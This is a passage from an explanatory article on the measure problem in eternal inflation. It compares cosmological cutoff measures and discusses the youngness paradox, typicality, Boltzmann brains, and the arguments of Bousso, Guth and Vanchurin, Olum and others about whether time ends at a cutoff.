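This restriction also removes the youngness bias. The false vacuum still grows exponentially, but nearly all of the new volume is out of the worldline's reach, so the patch never contains the huge number of young pockets that dominate the proper-time count.

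The measure's main success is its prediction of the cosmological constant. A larger constant makes the patch smaller, so fewer observers fit inside it. Life might be possible with a constant 1,000 times the observed value, but the measure makes anything more than about ten times that value very unlikely. In 2007, Bousso and colleagues wrote that the causal diamond agreed with the data significantly better than any other proposal.

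Later work on star formation gives a more mixed picture. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) discusses predictions that Luke Barnes and colleagues made in 2018, and concludes that the choice of measure is crucial. If one weights universes by mass, the observed cosmological constant is unusually small. With the causal patch or causal diamond measure, the median prediction falls below the observed value.

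The main objection to the causal patch is that its predictions depend on where the worldline starts. Most global cutoffs avoid this, because eternal inflation settles into the same steady growth from almost any beginning. De Simone and colleagues therefore find the dependence unattractive, but Bousso and colleagues see no reason why probabilities should not depend on how the universe began.

Bousso and Yang (2009), in *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation*, proved that a causal patch that begins in the longest-lived metastable vacuum gives exactly the same probabilities as a global cutoff in light-cone time. Light-cone time dates each event by how much of the future it can still affect. So a global cutoff need not produce the youngness paradox, and a measure based on one worldline can have a natural starting point.

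Because the two measures are equivalent, they also share their faults. Vilenkin and Yamada note that the light-cone cutoff overwhelmingly favours negative cosmological constants, so the matching causal patch must too. Like the scale-factor cutoff, the causal diamond requires vacua to decay faster than they produce Boltzmann brains.

### More recent proposals and tests

Physicists have also tried to avoid choosing a clock. Winitzki (2008), in *A volume-weighted measure for eternal inflation*, keeps only the rare histories in which inflation ends everywhere and produces a given finite volume, then lets that volume grow. Because the measure compares histories with the same final volume, it gives no extra weight to inflation that ends later. *End-of-the-World Branes and Inflationary Predictions for Rocky and Swampy Landscapes* (2024) cites two more recent proposals, Justin Khoury's accessibility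 measure and a "local Wheeler–DeWitt measure".

A measure that avoids the youngness paradox can still give bad predictions in some models of inflation. Tomberg and Dimopoulos studied models in which a nearly flat stretch of the potential produces small black holes in the early universe, and found that inflation continues forever inside some of them, creating new universes. If universes are weighted by volume and must contain life, the most likely one is smooth only on the scale needed for an Earth-like planet, whereas ours is smooth on far larger scales. They compare this mismatch to the youngness paradox but argue that the mismatch remains even with a better cutoff. They see it as a challenge to the models, but accept that one could reject volume weighting instead.

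The table below compares the main measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Youngness bias | Boltzmann brains | Main remaining objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper-time cutoff | Events before a fixed clock time | About exp(10⁶⁰) over 700 million years | Few in old pockets, but Boltzmann babies dominate | Predicts a much hotter sky |
| Single pocket | Volumes inside one infinite pocket | None | Infinitely many in the first extended version | Cannot compare discrete vacua without an extension |
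| Stationary measure | Each outcome from the start of its steady growth | None; slightly favours later observers | Very few | Needs extremely precise delays; may favour extreme Q |
| Scale-factor cutoff | Events before a fixed amount of expansion | About 1.2 per billion years | Few if vacua decay fast enough | Ambiguous where space stops expanding |
| Four-volume cutoff | Events before each path sweeps out a fixed amount of spacetime | Similarly mild | Few under similar conditions | Other clocks would work as well |
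| Causal patch | Events that could signal to the end of one worldline | None | Few if vacua decay fast enough | Depends on the starting state |

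## What does the paradox teach about reasoning as a typical observer?

The case against the proper-time cutoff is that, under this measure, almost all observers see a hotter sky than ours. This refutes the measure only if we are typical of those observers. Skies as cold as ours are rare under the measure, but the multiverse still contains infinitely many of them, so anyone who thinks we could easily be exceptions has no reason to reject the measure.

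### Humans and Jovians

In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) reject the assumption that we are typical. Suppose one theory of how life develops predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter, and a rival theory predicts none. Jupiter is much larger than the Earth, so if the first theory is true, its inhabitants far outnumber humans. They argue that it would be absurd to conclude that Jupiter has no intelligent beings just because humans would otherwise be unusual.

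Hartle and Srednicki trace the mistake to a single factor. If a theory predicts H humans and J Jovians, someone who thinks "I might have been a Jovian" multiplies its likelihood by H/(H + J), the chance that a randomly chosen being is human. With a thousand Jovians for every human, the theory becomes about a thousand times less credible relative to its rival before anyone has looked at Jupiter. The factor would be right if someone had picked one being at random from the whole solar system and found a human. Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as though this had happened when it had not. They add that whether we are typical depends on what we are compared with. For example, humans are not typical of all compact objects weighing between 10 and 100 kilograms.

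On their view, our evidence is only that our data occur at least once. They illustrate this with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue, which could stand for two temperatures of the background radiation. Each cycle has a probability p of containing observers. If N cycles are red, the probability that somebody sees red is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 10%, the probability that somebody sees red is 99.997% in a theory with 100 red cycles and 900 blue ones, and barely higher in a theory with 1,000 red cycles. Seeing red therefore does not help us choose between them. By the same reasoning, observing a 2.73 K sky cannot refute any theory in which such a sky almost certainly exists somewhere.

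### Can experiments do without typicality?

Bousso and colleagues reply, in their paper on Boltzmann babies, that this rule would end experimental science. Suppose one theory gives a tiny probability ε that an electron's spin will be measured as "up", and another gives the same probability for "down". Normally a single measurement would settle which theory is right. But if we ask only whether the result occurs in at least one laboratory, the relevant probability is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ, where L is the number of laboratories in the universe. If ε is one in a million and there are ten million laboratories, this is 99.995%, so neither result would rule out either theory.

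Repeating the measurement would help, but nobody could know when to stop without knowing L. If L is infinite, as it would be in eternal inflation, no number of repetitions is enough. Building a second laboratory would even make the results from the first less conclusive. Bousso and colleagues infer from the success of science that we are right to assume typicality. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) argues similarly but more cautiously that nearly all scientific inquiry has to assume that repeated measurements are typical of what they measure, though the assumption could be false.

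Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, traces the disagreement to what we count as our evidence. If observers in one region see result A and observers in 999 other regions see result B, both results certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But no observer sees both, and the probabilities of seeing them are 0.001 and 0.999. Page argues that a theory's probabilities for all possible observations should add up to 1, which makes atypical observations unlikely. He agrees that nobody selected us, but compares the case to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, whose supporters believe that every outcome happens but still calculate as if one were selected.

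The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Page accepts that a theory can survive if it makes us atypical, provided it was plausible enough beforehand. Hartle and Srednicki accept that we can favour typicality through prior probabilities, as long as we do so openly. Their later paper, *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), proposes testing a theory and a typicality assumption together, as a "framework". In the example above, seeing red favours the all-red theory by a factor of ten if we are typical of all observers, but favours neither theory if we are typical only of observers who share our data.

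*Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) extends this approach. For a fixed theory, assuming that we are typical makes our observations more likely, but if the theory can vary too, the best combination of theory and assumption may be one in which we are atypical. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) concludes that we should not reject a model in which we are atypical merely to find another in which typicality is reasonable.

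Strictly, the youngness paradox refutes the combination of the proper-time cutoff and the assumption that we are typical among all the observers it counts. This combination gives probabilities so small that no reasonable prior could make up for them. One could save the cutoff by dropping typicality, but this would gain little, since the cutoff was meant to turn numbers of observations into predictions for us.

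One might also doubt that probabilities mean anything when we can observe only one universe. Guth answered in the 1999 talk that a theory is testable whenever it gives some outcome a probability very close to zero or one. We should be surprised if twenty fair coins tossed together just once all landed heads, which has a probability of about one in a million, or if a roulette wheel with a million slots stopped at zero on its only spin. The proper-time cutoff gives a prediction this strong, so observing one universe is enough to test it. The scale-factor cutoff's mild preference for youth is too weak to test this way.

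### A nap of unknown length

Even a mild youngness bias raises a puzzle about probability. Guth and Vanchurin describe an experiment in which a fair coin flip decides which of two subjects naps for a minute and which for an hour. The subjects don't know the result and, on waking, can't tell how long they slept. How confident should a subject then be that the nap was the short one?

The obvious answer is 50%, because exactly one subject in each pair takes the short nap. A global time cutoff gives a different answer because copies of the experiment occur throughout the multiverse, and their number grows by some factor Z in the 59 minutes between the two waking times. The cutoff includes a waking from a short nap if the experiment began more than a minute before the cutoff, but a waking from a long nap only if the experiment began more than an hour before. The odds are therefore Z to 1 in favour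 of the short nap, a probability of Z/(Z + 1).

Suppose Z is 3. If 1,000 experiments began more than an hour before the cutoff, 3,000 began more than a minute before it. The count includes 3,000 wakings from short naps and 1,000 from long ones, so a subject who wakes should be 75% confident that the nap was short.

Now suppose the subject goes back to sleep without learning anything more, and the experimenter wakes both subjects just after the hour. Every experiment that reaches this point before the cutoff contributes one subject of each kind, so the probability is 50% again. The subject's probability has gone from 50% to 75% and back without any obvious evidence about the coin.

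Under the scale-factor cutoff, the effect is far too small to notice, because Z exceeds 1 by only about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁴ at today's expansion rate. But any Z other than 1 still raises the question of how the probability can change if the coin was fair and everybody wakes up.

### Does time end at the cutoff?

In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) answer the paradox by treating the cutoff as a real end of time, which some sleepers reach before their alarm goes off. This is more likely during a long nap, so waking up is evidence for a short one. By the later time when both subjects are awake, they have survived equally long, and the odds are even again.

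Their argument applies to any measure that keeps a finite region of spacetime chosen by geometry alone. Imagine observers who look at their watches at one o'clock and again at two. Wherever the cutoff falls, some of them have seen one o'clock but not two. Moving a global cutoff later does not make their share vanish, because new observers keep appearing at the same exponential rate. For the scale-factor cutoff, the share is

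1 − exp(−γΔt)

where Δt is the interval between the two looks in scale-factor time and γ is about 3. If probabilities are relative frequencies, this is each observer's chance of running out of time between the two looks.

Under the scale-factor cutoff, the expected time remaining is 5 billion years, with a 50% chance that time ends within 3.3 billion years and about a one in 5 million chance that it ends within the next thousand. The causal patch measure gives an expected 5.3 billion years and a 50% chance that time ends within 3.7 billion. But under the proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second, which Bousso and colleagues call the youngness paradox "in a new guise". The fact that time continues is enough to refute that measure.

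One objection is that the cutoff is only a calculating device, so the lives it interrupts are artefacts. Bousso and colleagues answer by comparing two civilisations that grow exponentially. In one, births eventually stop and everyone already born lives to see two o'clock, while in the other a comet suddenly kills everyone. Records that end before either event look the same, and both include people who have seen one o'clock but not two. Only the full history shows whether those people live to see two. In eternal inflation, however, the full history is infinite and gives no definite frequencies. Bousso and colleagues therefore hold that the cutoff defines the full set of events, so nothing lies beyond it that could show the interrupted lives are artefacts.

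"Eternal inflation predicts that time will end" argues that the end of time follows from three assumptions: the universe is eternally inflating, probabilities in a finite universe are relative frequencies, and probabilities in an infinite universe come from a geometric cutoff. It does not present the end of time as an established fact.

Guth and Vanchurin accept all three assumptions for the sake of argument but deny that the conclusion follows. About half of the integers from 1 to N exceed N when doubled, however large N is, yet every integer can be doubled. In the same way, every cutoff interrupts some lives, but all those lives continue beyond it.

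Guth and Vanchurin explain the changing odds by the order of counting. Suppose each experiment produces two reports, one for each subject, and we give odd numbers to the reports about short naps and even numbers to those about long naps. Listed in the order they are written, the reports run 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. But reports about short naps arrive sooner, so the order of arrival could match Guth's reordered list of integers. In that case, the share of reports about short naps rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although no report is missing. Results that arrive sooner get more weight, which Guth and Vanchurin call time-delay bias.

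They use bets to check that these probabilities are consistent. Suppose Z is 3 and a subject, on waking, wins $1 if the nap was short and loses $3 if it was long. The count includes three wins for every loss, so subjects break even on average. If everyone instead settles the bet just after the hour, wins and losses are equally common and fair odds are even. The experimenter, who stays awake, sees each subject take the short nap half the time and finds no sign of the multiverse in her records.

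The bias does not let anyone choose which universe to live in. Guth and Vanchurin imagine a physicist who hopes that a particle has one mass rather than another, and who arranges to sleep longer if a measurement gives the unwanted mass. On waking, the physicist should expect to find that the particle has the hoped-for mass. But once both possible waking times have passed, the two masses are equally likely at any given clock reading. The arrangement changes only how long the physicist is likely to be awake in each kind of universe during the first hour.

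The bias therefore matters directly only to people who are unsure what time it is. Guth and Vanchurin say that we are unsure in this way about the age of the universe, because we do not know how long a civilisation needs to evolve. So the cosmological paradox still counts against the proper-time cutoff, even if the cutoff is not a real end of time.

Both interpretations give a waking subject the same odds, so the nap experiment cannot show which is right. Guth and Vanchurin concede that they know of no physical mechanism that would make their way of counting correct. A real end of time would be a reason to count their way, since everything in a finite universe can simply be counted. But the only argument that time will end is that this way of counting seems to require it.

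### Two axioms that conflict

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, argues that the trouble goes beyond any particular cutoff. Olum proposes two axioms for a measure:

- **Stability.** Your probabilities should stay the same between two times if you learn nothing new and nobody's life begins or ends in between.
- **Agreement.** Indistinguishable observers who are together should agree on the chance of anything that they can all observe.

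Olum then imagines a machine that creates three identical people every hour, forever. One of the three has a blue card in a pocket and the other two have red cards, but none of them has looked. They share an apartment and know how the machine works, so they know that exactly one of them has a blue card. By the agreement axiom, each must assign a probability of 1/3 to having it.

The machine then shuts everyone in their bedrooms and rearranges the rooms into pairs. It matches the two people with red cards from hour N with the people with blue cards from hours 2N − 1 and 2N. The red cards from hour 1 go with the blue cards from hours 1 and 2, the red cards from hour 2 go with the blue cards from hours 3 and 4, and so on. Nobody is left over, even though the machine makes two red cards for every blue one. It slows time for those who must wait, so that every door opens when the clock inside reads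 12:30.

Everyone knew that the doors would open at 12:30, so nobody learned anything from their opening, and by the stability axiom each person's probability of having a blue card is still 1/3. But each pair now knows that exactly one of them has a blue card, so the agreement axiom requires 1/2. No measure can satisfy both axioms in this model, whatever clock it uses.

If time really ends, the contradiction disappears, because some people never reach the second meeting and those who do learn something by reaching it. Olum accepts this but points out that the universe is then finite and needs no measure. Olum sees no reason to introduce a cutoff to handle an infinite universe and then treat that cutoff as a physical boundary.

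Guth and Vanchurin would give up the stability axiom, and Olum uses an example to show what that could mean. You are outside your house when a tiger appears, and you are ten seconds from each of its two doors, one locked and one unlocked. You are 99% sure that the front door is the unlocked one, but under the measure, you will be 99% sure in ten seconds that it is the back door, though nobody will touch the locks. Olum considers it nonsense to run either to the front door, which you will think is locked when you arrive, or to the back door, which you think is locked now.

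Under the scale-factor cutoff, probabilities would shift by less than one part in 10¹⁶ in ten seconds, too little to affect any real decision. The example is still a serious objection to treating these numbers as ordinary probabilities, which guide action and change only for a reason.

Eternal inflation differs from the card model in some ways, and measures that compare whole pocket universes can satisfy both axioms in simple cases because they never cut off an observer's life partway through. But these measures have trouble with Boltzmann brains and with the strength of density ripples. Olum adds that they fail once pockets collide. He takes this as a sign that physicists need new ideas about probability, but he does not conclude that the universe must be finite.

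### Does the failure count against inflation?

Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb have argued that the measure problem undermines inflation's predictions. In their reply, *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013*, Guth, Kaiser and Nomura agree that the problem is unsolved and that these critics may reasonably find eternal inflation implausible because of it. But they argue that the problem arises in any theory where everything possible happens infinitely often, including cyclic models, in which the universe repeatedly expands and contracts.

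The critics also argue that inflation makes the observed universe unlikely. Data from the Planck satellite seem to favour inflation on a plateau, a nearly flat stretch of the inflaton's potential energy. In a simple potential with a plateau in the middle and steep sides, the sides allow a wider range of starting values and far more inflation, so the critics conclude that inflation should be exponentially more likely there than on the plateau.

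Guth, Kaiser and Nomura answer that extra inflation makes an outcome more likely under the proper-time cutoff, but not under the measures that physicists now consider acceptable. The critics recognise that the proper-time cutoff fails, yet this part of their argument depends on it. Their separate point about the wider range of starting values would be persuasive for a single field with random initial conditions, but not if the field first tunnelled out of another vacuum. Guth, Kaiser and Nomura say that nobody can yet calculate which kind of inflation is more common, and they do not claim that the plateau is likely.

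This seems a good answer to the charge that inflation predicts the wrong potential, but it is less effective against the complaint that eternal inflation makes no definite predictions about the multiverse as a whole. Guth, Kaiser and Nomura compare the situation to the 1920s, when quantum mechanics was incomplete but physicists could be confident that it would not predict cars tunnelling out of garages. Any acceptable measure must likewise agree with established physics. But if physicists choose a measure because it gives sensible answers, those answers cannot also count as evidence for it.

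The predictions that astronomers have tested, such as the flatness of space and the pattern of density ripples, depend mainly on the last stage of inflation. Physicists can calculate them for a given model without knowing how common that model is in the multiverse. The paradox therefore doesn't weaken this evidence, but it undermines claims that eternal inflation makes a universe like ours probable. Shimon (2026), in *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology*, lists the measure and youngness problems among the reasons to explore alternatives to inflation, but notes that they are most serious in models where inflation is eternal.

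The philosopher John Norton questions whether uncertainty must take the form of probabilities, as many physicists on both sides presume. In *Eternal inflation* (2018), he accepts that there is no unique probability measure over pocket universes but argues that a weaker kind of inductive reasoning still applies.

Comparisons of probability can fail in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. If the numbers on the tickets are only labels, one can relabel the even tickets as multiples of ten without changing anything physical. Neither set should therefore be more likely to contain the winner, even though counting in the usual order makes even numbers five times as common. If pocket universes are like these tickets, there is no fact about whether hot skies are more common than cold ones, and the youngness paradox cannot arise. But the multiverse explanation of the small cosmological constant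 relies on the same kind of comparison, so it loses its support too.
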